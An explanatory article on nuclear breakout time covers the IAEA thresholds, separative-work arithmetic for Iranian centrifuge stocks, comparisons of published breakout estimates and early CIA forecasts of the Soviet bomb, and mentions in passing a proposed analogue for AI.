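# Nuclear breakout time as a warning indicator, and its proposed use for AI

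## What breakout time measures and why it serves as a warning

Breakout time is how long a state would take to produce enough weapons-usable fissile material for one nuclear weapon after deciding to do so. Government agencies and independent analysts calculate it, usually in weeks or months, from the physics of uranium and plutonium and from counts of the state's machines and stocks of nuclear material. The term became familiar during the long dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, when negotiators made a one-year breakout time the standard for the 2015 agreement. Some writers have since proposed a comparable measure for AI systems.

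Almost no state is known to have attempted the open dash that breakout time describes, so analysts can't check the figure against many past cases. Those who use it as a warning rely on their understanding of how weapons programmes work, and chiefly on the fact that fissile material is harder to get than anything else a weapon requires.

### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

Fissile material can sustain an explosive chain reaction. For weapons this means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, both of which a state has to manufacture. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction, and less than 1% of it is the fissile isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, today mostly in gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders that separate the two isotopes by their slight difference in weight. Fuel for ordinary power reactors contains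 3 to 4% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90%. Analysts measure that effort in separative work units (SWU).

Plutonium is made in reactors that run on uranium, which turn some of the uranium-238 in their fuel into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so chemical methods are enough to separate them. But spent fuel is intensely radioactive, so workers have to handle it remotely behind heavy shielding, and tonnes of it yield only kilograms of plutonium.

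In a 1976 essay, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that designing a bomb and obtaining its other parts had been much easier from the start than obtaining concentrated fissile material. A state could also do the design work while its material accumulated, and agreements on nuclear cooperation did nothing to prevent this. If a government has finished its other preparations by the time it has enough material, therate-limiting step for its first weapon is the material.

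The amount of material considered enough for a bomb is a convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses a threshold called the significant quantity: 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recalls that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had argued that the agency should cut both values by a factor of about eight. The Arms Control Association puts the plutonium figure at 4 kg, half the IAEA's. Halving the threshold halves the breakout time for a state that starts with no stockpile and produces material at a steady rate.

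### What inspectors cover and what they leave out

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them and to accept safeguards, which are the IAEA's inspections and accounting. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, including material the state has not declared. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* lists three aims for these agreements: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency seeks credible assurance but acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

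The ordinary safeguards procedures do not cover all nuclear material. They do not apply to mining and ore processing, although a state that has accepted the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement dating from 1997, must report on its mines. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine propulsion, under an arrangement with the agency. The larger omission is everything in a weapons programme other than nuclear material. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, point out that no international institution has a formal mandate to assess work on warheads or delivery vehicles.

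The NPT also does not define what it means to "manufacture" a nuclear weapon, and a member can withdraw on ninety days' notice. A state can therefore come very near to a weapon while keeping the rules, and in Levite and Dalton's account, the treaty's negotiators understood this. Wohlstetter argued that in 1976 a country could, without violating its promise not to make a bomb, be closer to exploding a plutonium weapon than the United States was in the spring of 1947, when the American bombs lay in pieces and the army had no skilled team to assemble them. If a state may break the rules only hours before it has a bomb, other states need a way to measure how close it is before it breaks them.

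### Breakout time and its neighbours

Time to a weapon is longer than breakout time because it also covers weaponisation, the work of turning fissile material into a usable explosive device. In *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, the Arms Control Association stresses that breakout time for uranium ends when a state has enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb. The state would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, assemble it with other components and, for most military purposes, fit the result to a missile. A leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to build a bomb, so the breakout time was only about a quarter of the time to a weapon.

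Analysts end the measure at enough fissile material for a bomb because that material is made in large plants that inspectors visit and measure. The later work of building the weapon is easier to hide and its progress is harder to quantify, so outsiders can count on seeing anything only before the material is complete.

Sneak-out means making weapons material at secret sites instead of known, inspected ones. According to the Arms Control Association, the American intelligence community judged that Iran was more likely to take this route than to use its known sites. Breakout estimates do not cover sneak-out because they start from the machines and stocks that outsiders know about. Levite and Dalton presume that secrecy would slow a programme down, but they consider it extremely difficult to estimate rigorously by how much.

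Other terms describe a state's general position. Levite and Dalton use "nuclear latency" for the unintended build-up of relevant skills and facilities through a peaceful or other military programme, with no plan for a weapon. A state hedges when it deliberately creates the option to build a weapon and holds it in reserve. A threshold state has gone further. It has everything it needs to build a first nuclear device about three to six months after deciding to, but has not built one. Levite and Dalton place these positions on a scale with rough times attached.

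| Position on Levite and Dalton's scale | Rough time to a weapon |
|---|---|
| Latency: general technical capacity, no weapons aim | More than two years |
| Hedging: a deliberate, reversible option | More than six months |
| Threshold: a programme for material, basic weaponisation and delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready: components made but not assembled | Weeks |
| Cores and explosive packages complete, kept apart | Hours to days |

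The scale combines capability with intent, but breakout time measures only capability. Japan, for example, has had plutonium reprocessing technology since the 1970s and could probably build weapons within months, yet Levite and Dalton find little public evidence of active plans to do so. A state with the same plants and a secret plan to build weapons would have the same breakout time.

Capability itself has several parts. Levite and Dalton give a threshold state five attributes:

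1. Fissile material for the core.
2. Weaponisation and system integration, meaning the people, knowledge and facilities to build a warhead around that core.
3. Delivery vehicles that can carry the warhead to a target.
4. Militarisation, which takes in command and control, training, doctrine, security and upkeep.
5. Policy and strategy: a plan for moving quickly to production, and for drawing political benefit from holding back.

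A state can advance on the five at different rates. For example, it may have near-weapons-grade uranium but no workable warhead, or a missile and a warhead design but not the uranium.

An analyst could assess all five and estimate how long each missing piece would take, but almost everyone measures only fissile material. Levite and Dalton attribute this to the material being indispensable and comparatively easy to observe and quantify. The habit is reinforced by the fact that the one international inspectorate in the field deals only with nuclear material. They accept these reasons but think that measuring material alone can mislead badly. Calculations based on the material do not reveal misjudgments by a programme's own scientists or by foreign experts. The scientists may never have put the pieces together before and may underestimate the difficulty. The foreign experts tend to come from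 established nuclear powers and carry over assumptions about caution and reliability that a newcomer might not share.

### From a danger signal to an inequality

The idea that a warning must leave time to act is as old as nuclear arms control. In 1946 Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues advised the US State Department on keeping atomic energy peaceful in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Their criteria included danger signals that would "flash early enough" for other nations, alone or together, to take appropriate action. They doubted that inspection could provide such warning while dangerous plants stayed in national hands, so they proposed international ownership. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan that followed, and the world came to depend on inspection.

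Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later headed the American arms control agency, examined what happens after a violation is detected. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of being caught does not deter a violator who expects to gain more than it will lose from the consequences. He returned to the problem in a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, "After Detection—What?", with a ban on nuclear tests in mind. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarises Iklé's pessimistic answers. He thought that pressure from world opinion fades quickly and that sanctions are hard to sustain. Measures that merely restore the earlier military balance leave a cheat no worse off than before, so the injured states must be ready to go further and accept the burden of doing so.

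Albert Wohlstetter joined the two concerns in the 1970s. Effective safeguards, he wrote, meant detecting a government's approach to a bomb in time for other governments to do something about it, and no inspector could provide that for material only days or hours from use. Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of the Pearl Harbor warnings, used the phrase "critical time" in her 1978 study of India for the time a government still needed to make a nuclear explosive. Critical time is closer to time to a weapon than to breakout time, but both fit the same reasoning, which comes down to an inequality:

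**breakout time > detection time + response time**

Detection time is how long others need to notice that a breakout has begun. Response time is how long they then need to stop it. Suppose a state needs twelve months to produce the material, inspectors would notice within one month, and other governments would need six more to agree on pressure and make it effective. The response would take effect five months before the state had the material. If the state's breakout time fell to three months and nothing else changed, it would have the material four months before the response took effect.

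Only breakout time, the left-hand side of the inequality, comes from counting machines and material. Detection time depends on how often inspectors visit, what they are allowed to see and how fast their findings move through a bureaucracy. Response time depends on the type of response, since an air strike may need days of preparation and a sanctions campaign may take a year or more. Two governments with the same estimate of breakout time can therefore reasonably disagree about whether it is long enough.

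Cochran applied this reasoning to the IAEA's own detection targets. The agency aimed to detect an abrupt diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. States whose whole programme the agency had cleared could have longer intervals. Yet the agency estimated that a state that had prepared and tested everything else beforehand could turn separated material into weapon components in about one to three weeks. The state could therefore finish the components before the agency detected the diversion. In Cochran's view, even faster detection would not leave time for the agency's staff to report to its board and for the board to reach the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomacy. His case is strongest for states that already hold the material, because their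 breakout time is zero and they only have to make it into a weapon. A state that has to enrich uranium first gives its neighbours more time to respond, which is why most breakout estimates concern enrichment.

### Trusting an indicator by its record or by its mechanism

People can trust a warning sign because of its record, if it has come before many of the events it warns of and has seldom appeared without one. They can also trust it because they understand the mechanism that connects it to the event. A flood service will trust a gauge upstream of a town that has never flooded, because it knows how long the water takes to reach the town. Supporters of breakout time as an indicator have to rely on its mechanism, because its record is thin and suggests that it predicts poorly.

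Forecasts of nuclear proliferation did badly when they assumed that states able to build weapons would do so, roughly in order of technical skill. Albert Wohlstetter collected several of these forecasts. Soon after 1945, the chemist Harold Urey expected half a dozen nuclear powers in as few as five years. Around 1960, a well-known American study warned of up to ten new ones in five years, and the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow spoke of a dozen or more countries getting the bomb in about six years. In the 22 years after the first British test, only three more countries tested nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter concluded that political will mattered more than competence. Levite and Dalton count some thirty states that explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, and most of those that came near the threshold stopped or turned back.

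India was one of the few countries that went on to explode a nuclear device. It had separated plutonium by 1965. Homi Bhabha, who directed its atomic energy commission, said before his death in early 1966 that India could make a bomb in eighteen months, and by that spring other Indians were claiming six. The explosion came eight years later, in May 1974, so the six-month figure would have been wrong as a forecast. Predictions that India would not test were wrong too. Roberta Wohlstetter cites a 1973 report that American experts agreed India would not explode a device. The short critical time correctly described how soon India could make a bomb once it decided to, but gave no information about when it would decide.

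A breakout estimate has the same conditional form. If a state decides today to break out, and uses the plants that outsiders know about, it will have the material no sooner than a certain date. Because the estimate is conditional, years without a bomb neither refute nor confirm it. Testing it requires examining the six links in the causal argument.

1. **The material is counted correctly.** Existing stocks shorten the remaining work, so an error here shifts everything after it. Every accounting system has a margin of error, and Albert Wohlstetter warned that as stocks grow, even a small percentage becomes a sizeable amount.

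2. **The production rate is known.** For enrichment this means the number, type and efficiency of the centrifuges, how many would break, and how fast the operators could rearrange them. The Arms Control Association notes that a decade of IAEA reports had established the performance of Iran's oldest model fairly well, while its newer machines had no such public history. Partly for that reason, estimates in June 2020 ranged from three to six months.

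3. **There is no other route.** A secret enrichment plant or a hidden stock makes the calculation for the known sites irrelevant, however accurate it is. No physical law helps here, and outsiders depend on intelligence and on inspectors' rights to visit undeclared places.

4. **The weaponisation time is known.** It determines how much warning remains once the material exists. Former American officials have spoken of about a year for Iran, and the Arms Control Association of several months or longer. These are judgements about people and workshops that no inspectorate monitors, and a state that has done the work in advance could shorten the period a great deal.

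5. **The state decides to proceed.** Breakout time measures capacity and not intent, and the Arms Control Association observed that Iran's fell sharply between 2019 and 2020 without any sign of a decision to build a bomb. The Wohlstetters would have accepted the distinction and denied that the two are independent. A government can drift towards a weapon through programmes it sincerely regards as civilian, Roberta Wohlstetter argued, and the less time it still needs, the smaller the event that can tip it over. If she was right, a falling breakout time also makes the decision itself more likely, though by an amount that nobody can calculate.

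6. **Detection is timely.** Inspectors must see the first steps soon enough to leave room for a response, and governments must believe what they report. If inspectors lose access to the sites, detection time has no upper limit, and even a breakout time of a year guarantees no warning at all.

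## How a breakout estimate is calculated

For uranium, a breakout estimate is at bottom a division. Analysts work out how much enrichment a state still has to do to get one weapon's worth of material, then divide that by the amount its centrifuges can do in a month. They need four inputs:

1. the quantity of weapons-grade uranium that counts as enough for one weapon;
2. the uranium the state already holds, sorted by enrichment level;
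3. the number of its centrifuges and the yearly output of each;
4. the tails, meaning the share of uranium-235 that stays behind in the waste.

In Iran's case, IAEA inspectors reported the stocks of enriched uranium and the number of centrifuges. Analysts infer the output per centrifuge from those reports, use a standard figure for the amount of material needed for a weapon, and choose a value for the tails assay, which is the concentration of uranium-235 left in the depleted uranium.

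### The mass balance and the value function

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium, the feed, and puts out two, the enriched product and the depleted waste. Write F, P and W for their masses in kilograms, and xf, xp and xw for the share of uranium-235 in each. Apart from small losses no uranium disappears, so the total mass and the mass of uranium-235 must both balance:

**F = P + W**

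**F·xf = P·xp + W·xw**

Together these equations give the feed a plant needs for a given product: F = P·(xp − xw)/(xf − xw). Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calculated that a kilogram of 5% reactor fuel takes 11.75 kg of natural uranium if the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235. A kilogram at 93% takes 232 kg.

The balance gives the amount of uranium but not the effort of separating it. For that, analysts use the formula for separative work:

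**SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)**

**V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))**

Here ln is the natural logarithm and V is the value function, which gives each kilogram of uranium a number that depends only on x, its share of uranium-235. The number is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the total value of the two streams that leave the plant minus the value of the stream that entered. V has no unit, so separative work is expressed in kilograms, although it measures effort rather than the mass of product.

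*SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein, 2009) traces the unit to an unpublished paper that the physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1941. A year later, Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls derived the value function from the change in entropy when a mixed gas separates into its components. Bernstein, also a physicist, wrote that he could not follow their reason for one step, a division by the proportion of unlike pairs of molecules. The function is useful because a given centrifuge does roughly the same number of SWU a year whatever the enrichment of the gas it receives. Analysts can therefore rate a machine with a single number and add up work done at different enrichment levels.

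### Two worked examples

Suppose a state has only natural uranium, which contains 0.711% uranium-235. It wants one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, at 90% enrichment, and its operators leave 0.4% in the tails. The product is 25/0.9, or 27.8 kg. The mass balance gives the feed:

F = 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.004)/(0.00711 − 0.004) ≈ 8,000 kg

Nearly all of that, about 7,975 kg, leaves as waste. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.473 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Before rounding, the feed is 8,003 kg, so the work is:

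SWU = 27.8 × 1.758 + 7,975 × 5.473 − 8,003 × 4.869 ≈ 4,730

The physicist Richard Garwin independently calculated 170.42 SWU per kilogram for the same enrichment levels, which again comes to about 4,730 SWU for 27.8 kg. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, an American policy research group, published Garwin's spreadsheet in 2021.

If the state has 9,000 first-generation centrifuges that each do 0.8 SWU a year, their combined output is 7,200 SWU a year and the work takes 7.9 months. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, used a round 5,000 SWU for the same task in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), which would take these machines 8.3 months.

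In the second example the state already holds uranium at 60%. The goal is the same 27.8 kg, but the operators are in a hurry and leave 20% in the tails. They need only 48.6 kg of feed and discard 20.8 kg. The value function is 0.081 at 60% and 0.832 at 20%:

SWU = 27.8 × 1.758 + 20.8 × 0.832 − 48.6 × 0.081 ≈ 62

The same 9,000 machines do almost 20 SWU a day and would finish in about three days. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston, 2026) puts the work for Iran's whole stock of 440.9 kg at 564 SWU. That stock would yield nine significant quantities, which is also about 62 SWU each.

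### Why most of the work comes early

Changing the starting stock reduced the estimate from eight months to three days. The next table applies the formula to five starting points, all with the same goal, 0.4% tails and the same 9,000 machines.

| Feed | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Time | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 8,000 kg | 4,730 SWU | 7.9 months | 0% |
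| 3.5% | 800 kg | 1,810 SWU | 3.0 months | 62% |
| 5% | 540 kg | 1,420 SWU | 2.4 months | 70% |
| 20% | 127 kg | 486 SWU | 25 days | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 122 SWU | 6 days | 97% |

This is mostly because of the amount of material involved. In natural uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235 is spread through about 3,500 kg of metal, compared with 500 kg at 5% enrichment and 42 kg at 60%. Centrifuges have to process all of the gas, including the uranium-238 that the operators want to remove. By the time the product reaches 5%, more than nine-tenths of the original uranium has gone into the waste.

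The value function's curvature, which Bernstein gives as 1/(x(1 − x))², reflects the same fact. It determines how much work it takes to split a kilogram of gas into two halves that differ slightly in enrichment. The curvature is about 20,000 for natural uranium, 440 at 5% and 17 at 60%. A small step, such as a hundredth of a percentage point, therefore takes over a thousand times as much work per kilogram at the natural level as at 60%.

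A stock of enriched uranium represents enrichment work already done. Kemp (2013), in *Setting a Goal for Iran Talks*, pointed out that a state can therefore reach the same breakout time with a large stock and few centrifuges or with a small stock and many. If an agreement limited only centrifuges, the breakout time could still fall as the stock grew. Kemp published charts by Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland that negotiators can use to find which combinations of stock and centrifuges produce a chosen breakout time.

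### How the assumptions move the answer

The enrichment work is proportional to the amount of uranium assumed for one bomb, and organizations assume different amounts. The IAEA's significant quantity is equivalent to 27.8 kg at 90% enrichment, which gives 7.9 months in the first worked example. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group headed by David Albright, uses 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which shortens the time to 7.1 months. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, another American research group, assumes that 20 kg in gas form is enough, of which a fifth is lost in processing. Its figure shortens the time to 5.7 months.

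The estimate also depends on the tails, which the operators can choose. Lowering them from 0.4% to 0.3% in the first example saves about a quarter of the natural uranium but raises the work to 5,360 SWU and the time to 8.9 months. A state with plenty of feed and little time would choose higher tails instead. This choice explains why two physicists could publish very different figures for Iran's 60% stock in the same year. Holdren calculated that enriching all of it would take 1,500 SWU, while Goldston calculated 564. Holdren kept the tails at 0.3% and aimed for 93%, which would give 283 kg of product. Goldston's figure matches tails of 20% and a target of 90%, which would give about 250 kg but take less time.

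Even the enrichment of the stock can be uncertain. The IAEA reported Iran's material as enriched "up to" 60%, so Lincy and Milhollin (2025) assumed an average of 54% in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*.

Set-up time adds a fixed amount to the estimate. Operators have to switch a plant from making reactor fuel to making weapons-grade uranium, and little or no useful enrichment happens meanwhile. Adding two weeks changes an eight-month estimate only slightly, but it makes the three-day estimate in the second example more than five times as long. Breakages reduce the rate of enrichment instead. If a tenth of the machines failed at the outset and nobody replaced them, enrichment would take 11% longer.

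These choices can compound. During the negotiations over Iran's programme, an Iranian website published a study, apparently semi-official, claiming that Iran would need at least 18 months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, reworked it with its own data:

- The study had raised the work for one weapon from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU to allow for inefficiency, although its figures for centrifuge output already included inefficiency. Removing the double count reduced its range of 12 to 18 months to between 6.7 and 10.5.
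- It had started from natural uranium. Iran held ample 3.5% uranium, and using it brought the range down to 2.2 to 3.5 months.
- It had counted only the 9,000 centrifuges then enriching. Iran had another 9,000 of the same model installed, and including them halved the range to between 1.1 and 1.8 months.
- It had allowed at least six months for reconfiguring the plant. Albright and Stricker allowed some weeks and arrived at two to three months in all.

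Albright and Stricker's points about the double counting and the stock of 3.5% uranium are well supported. How long the changeover would take is a matter of judgement. They cite Iranian officials who had spoken of reconnecting the machines in about a day, but nobody outside Iran had seen the switch to weapons-grade production. The two estimates differed by a factor of six or more, although neither side disputed the separation physics.

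### The evidence for centrifuge output

The formula has had a long commercial test. Enrichment companies sell their services by the SWU, and Bernstein reports that Urenco, a British, Dutch and German firm, had delivered 200 million SWU by May 2007. A serious error in the formula would have shown up long ago as missing fuel. Lincy and Milhollin used Urenco's public calculator for their estimates, as did Holdren.

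Analysts infer the output of an Iranian centrifuge from inspection records, and the inference is fairly good for the first-generation model, the IR-1. Inspectors recorded how much enriched uranium the plant at Natanz had made between two dates and how many machines were running when they visited. Analysts use the formula to convert that production into SWU, then divide by the number of machines and the time. The Wisconsin Project reported that roughly 9,000 machines produced an average of 7.9 kg of uranium gas a day at about 3.5%, which amounts to some 1,960 kg of contained uranium a year. If the tails held 0.4%, that production took about 7,100 SWU, or 0.79 per machine, the figure the Wisconsin Project uses. If they held 0.3%, it took 8,500 SWU, or 0.94 per machine.

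Other estimates for the IR-1 mostly fall near that range. Kemp used 0.9 SWU a year and Heinonen gave 0.75 to 1. An earlier Federation of American Scientists paper, *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, put it at about 0.5. The Wisconsin Project warns that inspectors could count the running centrifuges only during their visits. A higher production rate might therefore mean better centrifuges or more of them running between visits. Iran could also have chosen to run them below capacity.

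The American government could check its assumptions more directly. *In U.S. Labs, a Race to Stop Iran* (Sanger and Broad, 2015) described a secret replica of Iranian nuclear facilities at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to the Arms Control Association's account of the reporting in *The New York Times*, the government used a set of IR-1 centrifuges to test its assumptions about their performance. Such tests would make American estimates for the IR-1 better founded than those of outsiders, but they would not show how well Iranian operators could run thousands of machines under pressure.

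There is less evidence on newer models, and estimates differ more. Iran claimed 6 SWU a year for its second-generation IR-2m and IR-4, while *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) cited expert estimates of 3 to 4. The Institute used a range of 3 to 5 for the IR-2m until the IAEA published data on a group of 164 machines, and then settled on 3.6. In a scenario with 3,000 such centrifuges at a secret plant, raising the assumed output from 3 to 5 SWU alone shortened the breakout time from 4.5 months to 2.2.

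Iran claimed that the IR-6, a third-generation machine, produced 10 SWU a year. Lincy and Milhollin assumed 6.6, based on a production line at the Fordow plant where IR-6 machines made the feed for IR-1 machines. They assumed that each IR-1 produced 0.8 SWU a year, calculated how much feed the IR-1s would consume, and then calculated how much work the IR-6 machines had to do to supply it. Any error in the IR-1 figure therefore carries over to the IR-6 figure. Goldston used IAEA data to estimate 912 SWU a year for a group of 175 IR-6 machines, or 5.2 each. Even at that lower rate, the group does the work of about 1,140 IR-1s, and Goldston calculated that it could enrich 60% uranium further to make enough for one weapon in 25 days.

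### How the main estimates compare

Several groups have calculated breakout time for 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges fed first with natural uranium and then with 3.5% enriched uranium, and this case gives the clearest comparison.

| Estimate | Quantity for one weapon | Output per machine per year | Time from natural uranium | Time from 3.5% uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinonen | About 27 kg | 1 SWU | 6 to 7 months | 3 months |
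| Wisconsin Project | 20 kg | 0.79 SWU | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| Albright and Stricker | 25 kg | 0.76 to 1.2 SWU | 6.7 to 10.5 months | 2.2 to 3.5 months |

For natural uranium, Heinonen and the Wisconsin Project give almost the same breakout time, but only because their differences cancel. Heinonen assumes that a weapon requires 5,000 SWU, a quarter more than the Wisconsin Project's 4,000, but also that each centrifuge has about a quarter more output. Agreement between two published estimates is therefore weak evidence that either uses the right inputs.

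The cancellation fails for 3.5% uranium. Heinonen's estimate of three months at 9,000 SWU a year implies about 2,250 SWU of work, more than twice the Wisconsin Project's 955. The formula gives about 1,810 SWU for a full significant quantity with 0.4% tails. Reducing the quantity to 20 kg lowers that to 1,310, and raising the tails to 1%, as the Wisconsin Project does, lowers it to 955. Richer tails use up more of the stock, but Iran had enough for about seven weapons under these assumptions, so an operator in a hurry might well have accepted the loss.

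Heinonen and the Wisconsin Project apply the formula more or less directly. The Institute starts with the same physics but lengthens the result. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, argue that the plain formula seriously underestimates the time a small and inefficient programme would take, because it describes an ideal plant that never mixes gas of different enrichments. They correct for this with operating data on Iranian centrifuges and several years of computer simulations by the Institute and engineers at the University of Virginia. Their estimate is also no longer a simple division, because they let capacity grow during the breakout as Iran brings stored machines back into use.

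Their breakout estimate for Iran in late February 2020 was 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. The low estimate assumes that most of the usable stock was enriched to 4.5% and adds no set-up time. At that level, Iran needed about 900 kg of enriched uranium gas for one weapon and had 1,113 kg. The high estimate assumes an average enrichment of 3.5%, at which Iran needed 1,250 kg and would have had to make up the shortfall with natural uranium. It also includes about twenty days of set-up, which account for nearly half the gap between the two estimates. The central figure is the average of the two. The range reflects uncertainty about the stock and the set-up time, but not about machine output, the amount of weapon-grade uranium needed for a weapon, or the operators' skill.

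Albright and Burkhard compared their calculator with earlier official estimates. For January 2016, when the limits of the nuclear agreement took effect, it gives a breakout time of 12.4 months, close to the American government's estimate of twelve. That result assumes that Iran would bring back only its stored IR-1 centrifuges. If it also brought back about 1,000 stored IR-2m centrifuges, the time would fall to seven or eight months. The two calculations are consistent when they share the IR-1 assumption, but their agreement can't show that either would have predicted a real breakout, because the official figure was also a calculation.

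### Assumptions that nobody has tested

Lincy and Milhollin note that Iran had still not produced weapons-grade uranium by June 2025. Analysts therefore could not check their estimates for the step to 90% against an actual Iranian run, so they assume that things go well for the state. Oelrich (2006) introduced a tool by Lucas Royland of the Federation of American Scientists in *New Uranium Enrichment Calculator* and stressed that it gave Iran's best case, without management errors, supply problems or misallocated resources. Kemp left out the time for adjusting the plant, losses from poor configuration, and crashes while people worked on the machines. Lincy and Milhollin call their result a minimum theoretical time, and Albright and Burkhard describe theirs as a credible worst case.

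This is a reasonable choice for a warning, but it means that most published breakout times are closer to lower limits than to forecasts. If the published estimate is three months, the operators would usually take longer. The estimates are not strict lower limits, however, because a state could build a weapon with less material than the convention assumes, or have centrifuges that nobody has counted.

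Analysts also disagree about whether an estimate should measure the time to one bomb. The Arms Control Association considers it highly improbable that Iran would leave the treaty for a single untested weapon. Producing material for more weapons takes longer, which gives inspectors more time to notice. Lincy and Milhollin therefore calculate the time for five warheads, the target Iran set when it first worked on nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks even one bomb matters, and Goldston suggests that a single successful test, with enough material in reserve for eight more weapons, would be a formidable deterrent.

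How much this disagreement matters depends on how enriched the state's uranium stock already is. Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project, modelled a secret plant with 3,132 newer centrifuges enriching enough uranium for five weapons. The plant would need about 16 months starting with natural uranium, five months with uranium reported as enriched "up to" 5%, and 15 days with uranium reported as enriched "up to" 60%. These times exclude building the plant and preparing the centrifuges. Estimating the time for five bombs instead of one adds a year or more if the state starts with natural uranium, but days if it holds 60% uranium, in which case preparing the plant may take longer than the enrichment.

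## Earlier forecasts from fissile material: the Soviet Union, China and Iraq

American analysts were estimating when rivals would get the bomb long before inspectors could count centrifuges. Like breakout estimates, theirs started from fissile material, because it was the hardest thing for a rival to get and seemed the easiest to measure from outside. Their errors about the Soviet Union and China concerned the amount of material, or the pace or method of production. Misread intentions cannot explain these errors, because both governments had already decided to build a bomb when the analysts made their estimates. Iraq came closer to the situation breakout time describes. In 1990 its leaders ordered engineers to extract highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel and make one bomb, but a war stopped them before they finished.

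### The Soviet Union and the supply of uranium ore

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb in a memorandum. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified papers, attributes this to how little contact the office had with scientific intelligence. By then, an Air Force weather plane had picked up radioactive debris on a 3 September flight from Japan to Alaska. On the day of the memorandum, a group of scientists that included Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American research, wrote to the Air Force about its evidence that a bomb had gone off. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

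The office first estimated a date for the Soviet bomb in 1946. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) found that the office's later revisions became more precise but less accurate. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as a "remotely possible" date for the first bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. Those dates remained unchanged until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

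| Date of estimate | Earliest possible bomb | Most probable bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | No date given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The analysts could see almost nothing of the Soviet programme. Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy in public when the war began, and the interior ministry ran the weapons plants deep inside the country. Outsiders did seem able to measure the supply of uranium ore, which limited the number of bombs because reactors need uranium to make plutonium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore with a uranium content of 50% or more, while Soviet plants often had to use ore with 1 or 2%. Britain and the United States were also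 buying up foreign supplies and restricting exports of equipment.

A second line of evidence contradicted the surveys. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making very pure metallic calcium. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and Steury writes that such a large amount could only have had a nuclear use. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed three railway cars of it leaving for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a team of German specialists was producing uranium. Analysts calculated from the quantity of calcium that the Soviet Union could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

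The analysts now had two indications of the Soviet uranium supply, the calcium and the geological estimate, and they trusted the geological estimate. In their report of 1 June 1947, they acknowledged that the calcium seemed to be meant for two plutonium reactors. But they put Soviet supplies at 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, and concluded that these could not support a project of that size. They inferred that the programme was going badly and had at best a very small pilot reactor. However, the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946. The analysts had no direct evidence of those mines, but the calcium was indirect evidence that the Soviet Union had a source of uranium they didn't know about.

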